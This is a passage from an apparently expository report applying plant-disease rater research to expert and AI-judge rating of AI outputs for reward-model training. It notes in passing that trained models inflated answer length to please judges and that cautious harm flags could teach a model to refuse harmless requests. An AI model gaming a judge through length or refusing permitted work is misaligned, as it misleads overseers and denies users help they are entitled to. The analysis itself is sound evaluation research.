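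| Decide whether an AI output is safe enough to use | Yes-or-no criteria, or levels with written definitions | Don't rely on comparisons, because the better of two outputs may still be unsafe |
| Have an AI judge score how much of something a text contains | One numerical scale that starts at 0 | Score a sample on a second scale to see whether the conclusions change |

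## Selecting, instructing and training expert raters

In *Plant disease severity estimated visually*, Bock, Chiang and Del Ponte (2021) consider raters probably the largest source of error in disease assessment. Plant pathologists have tried to reduce this error by choosing experienced people, explaining the task more carefully, letting raters practise on leaves of known severity, and giving them pictures to compare with the leaf. All of these can help, and an AI project can copy most of them if it has some items with trustworthy answers to teach from.

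### What experience adds

In the citrus canker study by Bock and colleagues, the five plant pathologists estimated diseased area more precisely than the 23 novices. For dead tissue alone, $r^2$ between estimates and measurements was 0.61 for the pathologists and 0.45 for the novices. For dead and yellow tissue together, it was 0.73 and 0.58. But when they counted the spots on each leaf, $r^2$ was above 0.9 for both groups, so experience made little difference.

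The same may be true of AI outputs. Almost anyone can check whether a reply includes a helpline number, so specialists' time is probably better spent on questions such as whether the reply understates a danger.

Experience also seems to help with yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Visual Assessment of Phony Peach Disease*, five experienced and five inexperienced raters judged every tree in the study's orchards, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, without knowing the results of a DNA test for the bacterium that causes the disease. Accuracy varied, but was higher among the experienced raters. *A case study for visual detection of a systemic disease* also found that experienced raters agreed more closely with the DNA test, and that raters became more consistent when they assessed the same orchards repeatedly.

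These are averages for groups. Bock and colleagues' 2021 review points out that some novices are naturally accurate and that experience does not guarantee accuracy. One experienced rater in the pecan study rated lightly diseased fruit almost four times too high. Someone can rate plants for years without discovering an error like that if nobody measures the leaves afterwards. A psychiatrist or lawyer who rates AI outputs is in much the same position, so a project should test candidates however long they have practised.

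### Telling raters what to look for

Besides experience, Bardsley and Ngugi studied computer training and human instruction, using peach and nectarine leaves. Three groups of raters assessed three sets of at least 103 leaves each, with measured severities from 0 to 100%. The largest improvement came from instructing inexperienced raters about the symptoms. Bardsley and Ngugi conclude that people with varying experience can estimate the severity of this disease accurately if they receive enough instruction.

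That would make sense if novices go wrong partly because they don't know what counts as disease. Someone who thinks yellow tissue is healthy will misjudge every yellowing leaf, however well they estimate area, and a sentence of instruction can fix that.

Bock and colleagues say the instructions should explain what healthy and diseased tissue look like, where the boundary between them lies, which other conditions look similar, and how to use the scale. The instructions should also warn raters about common errors, especially overestimating low severities and rounding to the nearest 5 or 10%. Bock and colleagues do not settle which parts of the instructions matter most, and they note that nobody had explored whether training or instruction helps people use class scales based on percentages. This is a serious gap for applying the plant findings to AI feedback, because AI raters mostly use short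 scales, yes-or-no criteria and comparisons.

### Practising on leaves of known severity

Computer programs for training raters appeared in the mid-1980s. The first showed trainees a fixed set of leaves. Later ones, such as *DISTRAIN* for cereal diseases (Tomerlin and Howell, 1988), could generate new leaves at random, so trainees could not memorise the answers.

R4PDE's *Training sessions* describes a newer program called TraineR. The user chooses the shape and colour of the leaf, the number and size of the spots, and how many attempts to make. The program draws a leaf, the user types in an estimate of severity, and the program shows the estimate next to the actual value. After the last attempt, it calculates Lin's coefficient and plots the errors, so trainees can see, for example, that nearly all their estimates were a few points too high. The drawings have no overlapping spots and only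 go up to about 60% severity. A second version, TraineR2, uses photographs of real symptoms.

In 2025, Cazon, Paredes and colleagues tested TraineR2 and a new set of standard area diagrams, separately and together, in *Optimizing visual estimation of peanut late leaf spot severity*. After training, Lin's coefficient reportedly rose from 0.82 to 0.91 and $r$ from 0.73 to 0.88. With the diagrams, Lin's coefficient rose from 0.89 to 0.96 and $r$ from 0.85 to 0.95. The two labels are probably swapped, because Lin's coefficient can't be higher than $r$, but the raters improved either way.

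Raters agreed most when they had both training and diagrams. The ICC was 0.84 with training alone, 0.93 with diagrams alone and 0.95 with both, so training added little for raters who already had diagrams.

In their 2021 review, Bock and colleagues warn that the benefits of training may also be short-lived and that raters need regular retraining. They cite only a 1995 paper by Parker, Shaw and Royle, which is separate from the same researchers' study of cereal leaves. R4PDE gives the same warning and says that how often raters should retrain still needs research. Some fading is reasonable to expect, since most skills decline without practice, but there is little basis for choosing between a retraining interval of a week and one of six months.

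### How standard area diagrams work

A rater who uses standard area diagrams finds the two pictures that the leaf falls between and estimates a value between them. If a leaf looks worse than the picture of 10% severity but much better than the picture of 25%, the rater might write 14%. Unlike a training session, the pictures remain available throughout the rating.

R4PDE's *Standard area diagrams* describes how to make and test a set:

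1. Collect at least 100 specimens from natural outbreaks, covering the full range of severities and the typical symptoms.
2. Measure the severity of each one by image analysis.
3. Choose 6 to 10 realistic pictures at roughly even steps of no more than 15 percentage points, with about two extra pictures below 10%.
4. Find at least 15 raters who have never used the set. Give them standard instructions and have them rate at least 50 specimens, first without the pictures and then with them.
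5. Ideally, repeat both rounds with the same people one or two weeks later, to see how much of the improvement came from practice.

Raters sometimes misuse the diagrams by treating them as the only permitted answers, giving every leaf the value of the closest one. Bock, Hotchkiss and Wood (2016), in *Assessing disease severity*, tested how this affects accuracy. Twelve people rated 20 images of pecan scab with sets of three, five, seven and ten diagrams. When they estimated to the nearest percent, three diagrams reduced the error of inaccurate estimates as much as ten did. When they had to choose the closest diagram, only the set of ten was about as accurate as percentage estimates made with diagrams.

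For example, three pictures might show leaves with 5, 30 and 60% disease. A rater who treats the pictures as classes must record a leaf with 17% disease as 5% or 30%, but one who uses them as guides can still write 17%.

### How much diagrams help

A 2022 meta-analysis combined 72 studies in which 823 people estimated severity both with and without diagrams. The table gives averages for the raters' regression lines.

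| | Without diagrams | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Precision ($r$) | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Intercept (ideally 0) | 3.41 | 0.76 |
| Slope (ideally 1) | 1.09 | 0.97 |

According to these averages, people would rate a leaf with 5% disease at about 9% without diagrams and about 6% with them. They would rate a leaf with 50% disease at about 58% without diagrams and about 49% with them. The share of variation in the estimates that did not follow actual severity ($1 - r^2$) also fell by more than half, from 24% to 11%.

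The researchers excluded 75 of the original 923 raters (8%) for extreme results, defined as an $r$ below 0.3, an intercept more than 30 points from zero, or a slope above 5. They also dropped studies with fewer than six raters. Removing outliers makes sense for estimating a typical effect, but the averages then exclude the worst raters. An AI project with no reference items could not identify these raters.

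Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement as well, because people rated without the diagrams first and with them second.

Diagrams helped most with diseases that cause many small, separate spots and rarely affect more than half of the leaf. These are also the diseases whose severity people find hardest to estimate unaided. The meta-analysis found no clear advantage for photographs over drawings, or for sets with more pictures.

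Diagrams helped weak raters more than strong ones. R4PDE gives Lin's coefficients for 20 people who rated soybean rust, and the average rose from 0.80 without diagrams to 0.96 with them. The least accurate person improved from 0.53 to 0.95, and the most accurate from 0.90 to 0.98. Some of this difference was inevitable, because a person who starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10. People who did badly in the first round partly through bad luck would also tend to do better in the second without any help. Still, the weakest rater ended up almost as accurate as the strongest, so a project with good examples can be less strict about whom it recruits.

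### When the diagrams are the problem

Franceschi, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *A new standard area diagram set for assessment of severity*, compared two sets of diagrams for soybean rust. Researchers in Brazil had used the old set for years in national fungicide trials. It had six grey pictures, and only three covered severities from 18% to 78.5%, because the designers wrongly assumed that people perceive severity on a logarithmic scale. The new set had ten colour photographs, four showing 5% severity or less and the others spread up to 84%.

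The researchers randomly assigned 37 people with no experience of rating plant disease to use either the old diagrams (19 people) or the new ones (18). Each person estimated the severity of disease on 50 leaflets, which appeared on a screen for 30 seconds each, then rated them again in a different order after a 15-minute break. The first two rows of the table come from curves that the researchers fitted to the estimates.

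| | No diagrams | Old diagrams | New diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for a leaflet with 50% disease | 56% | 43% | 50% |
| Standard deviation among raters for that leaflet, in points | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| Average Lin's coefficient | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| ICC | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The new diagrams helped a great deal. The old diagrams turned overestimates into underestimates of about the same size, so average accuracy hardly changed. They also reduced accuracy, by up to 0.15 on Lin's coefficient, for about a third of their users, who had rated well without help.

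The two sets differed in the number, spacing and colour of their pictures, so the trial can't show which change mattered. The faults of the old set went unnoticed because its original test involved only four inexperienced raters and only seven leaflets with more than 40% disease, the range where the errors were worst.

In simulated trials of two fungicides, one of which reduced disease by five percentage points more than the other, researchers needed about 40 leaflets per plot with the old diagrams and about 20 with the new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

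### Rubrics written by people and by models

An AI project can give raters a rubric in place of a description of symptoms, but raters then depend on whoever wrote the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of AI responses for testing rubrics. The researchers looked for difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident.

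Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the responses, so they could not adapt the criteria to fit an answer they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping the criteria the annotators agreed on and removing any that were subjective or unnecessary. Each finished rubric had 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions.

Two people with experience of evaluating language models chose the better response in 100 of the pairs, using the human-written rubrics and, separately, rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. They were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with the generated ones. Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the generated ones.

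A generated rubric can mislead even a careful rater. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated rubric covered the calculation instead, so a rater who followed it exactly would wrongly choose a response that assumed 3%.

These results need caution because only two people took part, and their choices counted as "right" when they matched what other people had already preferred. The two also never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the study can't show how much the human rubrics helped and how much the generated ones did harm.

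Adding more criteria did not make up for poor ones. Gemini 3 Flash judged 75.4% of pairs correctly with two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. Its accuracy stayed at about 57% as Zhang and colleagues gave it more generated rubrics. A project without a long expert rubric may therefore do better with two or three expert criteria than with a long generated checklist.

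### A procedure for AI feedback

The procedure below adapts these methods to experts who rate AI outputs. It is inferred mostly from people who estimated how much of a leaf was diseased, and may work less well for judgements of advice or writing.

The first step is to test candidates on reference items before hiring them. The test should include the kinds of outputs they will rate, because people who are very accurate over a wide range can be poor within a narrow one, as El Jarroudi and colleagues found on wheat. The items also need well-supported answers. Good sources include runnable code, facts that can be looked up, and responses with a deliberately added flaw.

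A short test lets through too many weak candidates. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a candidate is right 70% of the time. The table shows the chance that this candidate passes, assuming the items are independent.

| Number of test items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 2% |

The test should leave out questions on which competent experts hold different standards, because the project would otherwise be selecting people for their opinions. For example, if one of the three psychiatrists had written the answers on boundaries and disclaimers, another might have failed for disagreeing about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

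Second, the instructions should define each boundary. For leaves, that includes whether yellow tissue counts as diseased. For a chatbot, it could include how to score a reply that recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Two experts could draft the rules separately before they see any responses, as the annotators did for RubricBench, because raters are likely to disagree where the drafts differ.

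Third, raters should see graded examples across the whole range and be able to refer to them while they work. More of the examples should come from the levels where most outputs fall. If the scale allows scores between the examples, raters need to know that they may use those scores.

Examples of AI outputs are harder to choose than pictures of leaves, because an answer can be mediocre in many ways. If every excellent example is long and every poor one is short, raters may learn to reward length. A project can avoid this by including a short excellent answer and a long poor one.

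Fourth, raters should get feedback on each practice item, showing their own score, the reference score and the reason for the reference score. After a few dozen items, a summary of their errors is more useful than a single mark, because a rater who is consistently too generous needs different advice from one who is erratic.

Fifth, a project should retest raters on a schedule by mixing new reference items into their ordinary work without telling them which they are. These items should be spread through each session and across weeks, because Parker and colleagues found that estimates varied considerably over short periods. How often raters will need retraining can't be known in advance, but a project can find out by comparing scores from the first day, the first week and the first month. It should also record how long each rating takes. Bock and colleagues report in their 2021 review that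 faster raters tended to be less precise, so paying people per item could undo some of the benefit of training them.

Finally, the project should replace raters who remain inaccurate after instruction and practice, as Bock and colleagues recommend for those who are consistently very inaccurate. A rater with a steady bias may be worth keeping, because the project can correct their scores. Before dismissing anyone over a disputed item, the project should ask for their reasons, in case the reference answer is wrong.

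The AI studies in earlier sections give little evidence about training raters. The second VERA-MH study and the study of the three psychiatrists both calibrated their raters first, but neither had an untrained comparison group.

A more informative trial would randomly assign experts to receive written boundaries, graded examples, individual feedback or none of these, then test them on new items that same day and again a month later. Plant pathologists already test diagrams in a similar way, so the trial would not be difficult to design. The main requirement would be the experts' time.

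### Teaching everyone the same mistake

Raters who learn from reference answers also learn any mistakes in them. The old soybean diagrams show how this can happen. On a leaflet with 50% disease, people who used the diagrams differed less from one another, but their average estimate went from too high to too low. The ICC hardly changed, so this shift could not be detected from it.

The procedure above could have the same effect on an AI project. Suppose the person who writes the reference answers rates long responses one point too high on a 5-point scale. Raters will see this in the examples, and feedback will mark them wrong whenever they rate a long response fairly. Their retest scores will then improve, because the retests use the same person's answers. Raters who keep rating long responses fairly will look inaccurate, and the project may replace them. Agreement will then be high, and the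 reward model will learn from very consistent ratings that all favour long responses.

To catch this, the project needs some answers that did not come from the people who ran the training. It could set aside items that a computer can check or that have a known flaw, and compare the size and direction of raters' errors on them before and after training. Where no such check exists, a few experts who have not seen the training materials could rate a sample. If the trained raters' judgments have moved away from those of the outside experts, someone should look at the items and work out which group has the better reasons, because the outside experts may be wrong too.

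These checks need enough raters and enough difficult items to reveal a fault. The original test of the old soybean diagrams had too few of both.

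## Assigning items and combining ratings

Even well-trained raters differ, so researchers have to decide who rates which items and how to combine several ratings of an item into one score. Assigning raters poorly can make two identical treatments look different, and averaging the ratings afterwards won't fix that.

### Why one rater should not score a whole treatment

Plant pathologists advise using as few raters as possible in a trial, choosing accurate ones, and assigning them at random across the plots if one person can't do all the work. Each extra rater brings a different bias, and these differences add to the variation that can hide a treatment's effect. In some large trials, one person does all the rating while helpers collect the leaves and write down the numbers.

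Suppose a fungicide reduces average severity from 25% to 20%, and two people share the work of rating the leaves. One is accurate, and the other is rater A from the five-leaf example, who rates every leaf 8 points too high.

| Who rates what | Untreated leaves | Treated leaves | Apparent effect of the fungicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rater takes the untreated leaves, A the treated | 25% | 28% | 3 points more disease |
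| A takes the untreated leaves, accurate rater the treated | 33% | 20% | 13 points less disease |
| Each takes half of both | 29% | 24% | 5 points less disease |

Only the last arrangement gives the right difference. With the other two, rating more leaves would just make the wrong answer look more certain.

Random assignment balances the raters on average, but by chance one person may still get more of the treated leaves. Vincelli and Hershman, in *Assessing Foliar Diseases of Corn, Soybeans, and Wheat*, give a rule that prevents this. They divide a trial into replicates that each contain every treatment once. Two raters can work together in every plot or take separate replicates, but they should never split the plots within a replicate. They also recommend rating without knowing the treatment, and taking breaks only between replicates so that if a rater becomes stricter after lunch, the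 change affects all the treatments in a replicate equally.

Statisticians call such a group of plots a block. According to *Design and analysis of efficacy evaluation trials* (2012), a standard from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), blocks can control for differences in how people carried out the assessments as well as differences in the field.

Of the four wheat raters, two tended to overestimate disease severity and one to underestimate it. In *Disease severity estimates*, their average ratings often differed significantly, but each rater assessed both sprayed and unsprayed plots and could distinguish the two. If the underestimator had rated only sprayed plots and an overestimator only unsprayed ones, the fungicide would have looked more effective than it was.

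For AI outputs, the natural block is one request and every model's reply to it. One person should rate all the replies in a block, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. In the psychiatrists' study, where all three rated every reply, rater A's scores averaged 4.19 and rater C's 3.64. If A had rated only GPT-5's replies and C only Claude's, GPT-5 would have gained about half a point on a 5-point scale just because A rated more generously.

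A company could make this mistake without noticing, for example by hiring new raters when it releases a new model. It can guard against this by mixing some of the old model's outputs into the new raters' work.

Balanced assignment fully cancels a rater's bias only if the bias is constant. A rater who overestimates by half would record 20% and 25% as 30% and 37.5%, making the difference 7.5 points instead of 5. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel out either.

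### Using shared items to estimate rater effects

Having everyone rate everything is expensive. For trials with many treatments, EPPO suggests considering designs such as incomplete blocks, in which each block contains only some of the treatments. An AI project can do something similar by giving each rater a different set of items and making the sets overlap. It can then fit a simple model:

$$\text{score} = \text{item quality} + \text{rater effect} + \text{random error}$$

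If raters A and B score the same 40 items and A's scores average 0.6 points higher, A is probably more generous by about that much. The project can then adjust for the difference on all their other items. If they shared no items, A's higher average could mean either that A is more generous or that A received better outputs.

The overlap has to be fairly large. If each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of the estimated difference between two raters who share $m$ items is $0.8\sqrt{2/m}$. That is 0.36 points for 10 items and 0.18 for 40. With only 10 shared items, a measured difference of 0.6 points would be compatible with no real difference.

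The overlaps also have to connect all the raters. Suppose A shares ten items with B, B shares ten others with C, and C shares ten others with D. The project can then compare A with D only by adding up three uncertain differences, which gives a standard error of 0.62. If all four rate the same ten items, the standard error is 0.36 for every pair.

Randomly assigned items can also reveal rater effects without overlap, because over many items each rater should receive outputs of about the same average quality. If the outputs' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 random items per rater give about the same precision as 40 shared ones. Shared items also show which outputs raters disagree about.

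The shared items should include every model's outputs. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries deviated by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's, so an adjustment based on one model's outputs may not suit another's.

A project may also need a separate adjustment for each criterion. Psychiatrist C scored 0.55 points lower than A overall but 0.41 points higher on severity of harm. Raising all of C's scores by 0.55 would widen the gap on severity to 0.96 points.

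No adjustment can restore distinctions that a rater never made. C gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, and changing all the 2s to 3s wouldn't show which replies C thought were better. An adjustment also can't remove a bias that all the raters share, because it only makes their ratings more consistent with one another.

### What averaging removes

Suppose every rater's estimate is the actual value plus a shared bias, $b$, and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ raters divides the variance of the random error by $n$ but leaves the bias alone. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

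$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The square root of this is the typical size of the error. The table shows it in percentage points for $\sigma = 10$ and three sizes of bias.

| Number of raters | Shared bias of 8 | Shared bias of 4 | No shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

If raters share a bias of 8 points, the error never falls below 8 points, however many raters there are. Four raters with a shared bias of 4 points do better than a hundred with a bias of 8. After the first few raters, money is usually better spent on finding and correcting the bias than on adding more raters.

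Biases that differ from person to person partly average out, because some people are generous and others harsh. One rating from each of four people is therefore usually better than four ratings from one person, whose bias would affect all four.

This is compatible with the advice to use few raters, which is mainly for comparing treatments. If the same people rate both treatments, their constant biases cancel, so a few accurate raters are enough. Biases don't cancel this way when someone needs to know how much disease a field has or whether a chatbot meets a minimum safety standard, so there is more reason to use several raters.

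Raters' errors may not be independent either, particularly if the raters learned from the same examples. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.25, the error of the average will be at least half that of a single rater, however many raters there are. For $\sigma = 10$, the average will have an error of at least 5 points, even with no overall bias. AI judges could easily have this problem, since developers train many of them on similar text.

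### How many experts make a reliable average?

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating:

$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

Here $R_1$ is the ICC for one rater and $R_n$ is the ICC for the average of $n$ raters. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC was 0.269, so for three raters the formula gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.269}{1 + 2 \times 0.269} = 0.525$$

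which is the value that Jafari and colleagues report. Eight psychiatrists would reach 0.746 and nine would reach 0.768, so a project would need nine to pass 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" in the guidelines the researchers used.

Nine psychiatrists are probably too few for most of the individual factors, because the pooled figure for all eight factors is higher than the separate ICCs for six of them. By the same formula, a project would need 8 psychiatrists to pass 0.75 on active listening but 32 on boundaries. The formula also assumes the additional psychiatrists would resemble the original three, who are a very small sample of their profession.

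Even with nine psychiatrists, the averages could be reliable but wrong, as the soybean raters' combined estimate was.

### When a reliable average mixes two standards

Suppose many psychiatrists rate two replies for boundaries. Both replies recommend seeing a doctor, but only one says it comes from an AI. Psychiatrists who follow A's standard give both replies a 4, while those who follow C's give a 4 to the reply with the AI disclosure and a 2 to the other.

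The reply without the statement averages 3.2 if 60% of the psychiatrists follow A's standard, and 2.4 if only 20% do. With enough psychiatrists, either average would be very reliable, because another large group with the same mix would produce the same number.

But the reward for saying "I am an AI" would be 0.8 points in one project and 1.6 in the other, only because the projects hired different people. A model trained on these averages would learn a compromise that depended on who was hired. Anyone who wants to average the standards should at least choose the weight of each one deliberately.

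### Five ways to combine ratings

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Raters are about equally accurate, and their errors are independent and centred on the right answer | Raters share a bias, follow different standards, or include someone much worse than the rest |
| Majority vote | Each rater is right more often than wrong, and errors are independent | Most raters make the same mistake, or the size of the majority matters |
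| Correction for rater effects | Each rater's bias is steady, and shared or random items connect the raters | The bias depends on the item, or a rater gives nearly everything the same score |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | The estimates are sound and apply to all the items | The estimates reward agreement with a biased majority, or someone is good at judging only some topics |
| Separate labels | Disagreements reflect stable standards, and someone will later choose among them | Most of the disagreement is noise, or there are too few ratings for each standard |

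As the calculation for the lawyers showed, majority voting magnifies a modest advantage in accuracy, but it also magnifies a disadvantage. If nine independent raters are each right only 40% of the time on a difficult kind of item, the majority is right 27% of the time. A vote also treats a 5–4 split the same as a unanimous decision, although the close vote is a sign that the item needs another look.

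A plain average of ratings can be less accurate than the best single rater. If two unbiased raters make independent errors with standard deviations of 5 and 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so using only the more accurate rater would be better. A plain average of two such raters beats the more accurate one only if the other's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times as large.

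Weighting solves this problem if each rater's accuracy is known. The best weights are proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, which here means 80% for the better rater and 20% for the other. The typical error is then 4.5 points, so even the weaker rater helps a little.

Raters' accuracy is hard to estimate without known answers. Many methods estimate it from each rater's agreement with the others. In the five-leaf example, this would give most of the weight to A and C, who share a bias, and very little to B. Basing weights on reference items is safer.

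Keeping the labels separate avoids these problems by postponing the decision. A project might train one reward model on ratings that follow A's standard and another on ratings that follow C's. But each reward model would have less data, and the developer would still have to decide which one to use to train the chatbot.

### Learning how much to trust each expert

Recent methods estimate the experts' reliability while training the reward model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert $k$ a trust value, $\alpha_k$, and add it to the usual formula for pairwise comparisons:

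$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A trust value of 1 gives the usual formula. An expert with a value of 0 chooses at random, so the reward model learns nothing from that person. An expert with a value of −1 tends to choose the output with the lower reward, and the method uses those choices in reverse.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the model has learned what people want or the opposite. Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting with all rewards equal and all experts equally trusted, so that the majority's judgments move the rewards toward its preferences before the trust values diverge.

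They tested this with four simulated experts in 200 runs. The method found the right direction every time when three experts were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, but it was wrong every time when those numbers were reversed. It also worked well with simulated experts on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot arm open a door, but only when the reliable experts outnumbered the others.

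Overlap matters here too. The researchers prove that comparisons can determine the rewards and trust values, apart from direction and scale, if shared comparisons connect the experts. In most of their experiments, each expert judged a different set of pairs. The shared reward model still linked the experts in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Real experts are unlikely to prefer bad answers consistently. They are more likely to agree on some things and disagree on others, and a single trust value can't represent that. If most experts in a project didn't care whether a reply said it came from an AI, the choices of someone like C might look unreliable. The method could then give C less weight on every topic, including suicide risk.

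Hosseini and colleagues also describe more flexible methods. One lets an expert's reliability vary with the situation. RE-PO estimates both how reliable each person is and how likely each label is to be correct. PrefMoE learns several reward models and combines them differently for different behaviours, which may work better when experts have different standards.

### Using two AI judges as a training reward

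In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice and combination of AI judges affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to answer medical questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training favoured those that an AI judge, using a rubric, scored above average. The researchers varied only the judges and the way of combining them, then tested the trained models on HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations in which physicians often disagreed.

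| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with strong disputes dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence with strong disputes dropped | 0.364 |

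Changing only the judge moved the score from 0.296 to 0.339. The unweighted average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone, which can happen when one rater is much less accurate than the other.

When an answer's two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with the average for the other answers to that question, so the answer had no influence on training. This affected about 5% of answers for Gemini and DeepSeek.

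The confidence weights came from the probabilities that each judge gave to the ratings from 1 to 5. A judge almost certain of a 4 got more weight than one torn between 2 and 4. These weights didn't help when disputed items were kept. The ideal weights depend on each judge's accuracy, and a confident judge can be wrong.

The gains from dropping disputes are uncertain, partly because GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the grader of the final test. When a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regraded the answers, combining confidence weighting with dropping disputes still came first, with 0.355 compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. But Gemini and DeepSeek with disputes dropped fell to 0.322, so only one of the two pairs beat its better judge.

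The results also depended heavily on the cut-off. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314. Dropping 2% of answers lowered this to 0.273, dropping 5% raised it to 0.330, and dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would hurt when dropping 5% helped, so some of the variation may be due to chance differences between training runs. When GPT-4o mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek just helped decide which answers to drop, the score rose only from 0.339 to 0.342. On a separate test of science questions, the best combination was not statistically significantly better than the best single judge.

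Combining judges also can't remove a bias they share. The model's answers to the 1,000 questions grew from about 1,600 characters to 4,300 after training with DeepSeek as the only judge, and to 3,900 with GPT-4o mini. If both judges reward length, they will agree about long answers, so averaging their scores or dropping the items they disagree on won't correct the bias. Penalising length directly worked better. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a penalty kept answers to about 1,800 characters and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, although this test cut off very long answers, which may have favoured short ones.

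### When the disputed items are the dangerous ones

Dropping disputed items makes sense if the disagreement is mostly noise, but sometimes one rater has caught a serious problem that the other missed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say no, but the model's answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Dropping the answer discarded DeepSeek's correct low rating along with GPT-4o mini's mistaken high one.

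Such cases may be concentrated in the areas that matter most. The three psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and hallucinations than on replies about ADHD, so a rule that dropped their largest disagreements would probably remove a larger share of the replies on the dangerous topics. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could exclude safety problems that only one judge catches.

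A higher overall score might not reveal the loss. On 132 HealthBench conversations about clear emergencies, all seven training setups tested, including the best one, did worse than the untrained model. Dropping disputes can't be the main cause, because training with single judges had the same effect. But the result shows that average quality can improve while performance on emergencies gets worse.

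Judges sometimes appear to disagree only because one is stricter. In four additional runs with GPT-4o mini and the newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about 25% of answers, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating for 99.6% of the dropped answers. A constant difference in strictness does no harm in this kind of training, because the algorithm compares answers to the same question with each other. A project could therefore subtract the judges' average difference before deciding which answers they still disagree on.

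The project should then compare the topics of the dropped items with those of the whole set. If suicide accounts for 5% of all items but 20% of the dropped ones, the filter is disproportionately removing examples that a safety project needs. An expert should review the dropped items and record why the raters disagreed.

When there is no time for review, a project could use the most cautious rating for possible harm. This protects against a danger that only one rater notices, but false alarms increase with the number of raters. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, independently of the others, at least one of three raters will flag 14% of them, and at least one of nine will flag 37%. A model trained on those ratings might learn to refuse harmless requests. With a large panel, it may be better to require flags from two raters, or to review any reply that gets a single flag.

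## How rating errors affect trained models and decisions

How much a rating error matters depends on what people do with the ratings. A rater who scores every leaf too high can still identify the better fungicide. Errors do more harm when the ratings are used to train a language model, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores higher, even if it scores higher only because of a rater's mistake.

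### Twenty-two raters looking for the same genes

Poland and Nelson tested whether a search for resistance genes would give different results depending on who rated the plants. Their 191 maize lines all descended from a cross between the same two parents, so each line carried one parent's version or the other's at most points in its DNA. If lines with one version have less disease on average, a resistance gene is probably nearby. The researchers made this comparison at 701 markers along the DNA and repeated the search for each rater.

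The raters estimated how much of the leaf area northern leaf blight had killed. In the second year, four raters used both a percentage scale and a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the others one of the two. Each line grew in two plots that year, so the correlation between a rater's scores for the two plots shows how repeatable the scores were.

| Correlation between the two plots | Percentage | 0-to-9 scale |
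|---|---|---|
| One rater, on average | 0.764 | 0.603 |
| All raters' scores averaged, first visit | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| All raters' scores averaged, second visit | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Even a perfect rater's repeatability would probably be below 1, because two plots of the same line can have different amounts of disease. Averaging the ratings of everyone who used the 0-to-9 scale gave results about as repeatable as one typical person's percentage ratings.

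The two visits also provided a check on the raters. The plants had finished growing and few leaves were dying of age, so a line should have had at least as much disease on the second visit as on the first. Some raters gave fewer than 1% of the lines a lower score the second time, but others did so for more than half.

Despite these errors, the raters' scores mostly led to the same genes. Every rater's scores revealed the locations with large effects, but only some raters' scores revealed those with small effects. When all the scores were combined, the search found nine locations using percentages and eleven using the 0-to-9 scale, most of them the same. A second statistical method gave almost identical locations for the two scales.

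The estimated sizes of the effects varied much more between raters. At some locations that were detected using any rater's scores, the effect estimated from one person's ratings was three times as large as the effect estimated from another's.

### Why the locations agreed and the effects did not

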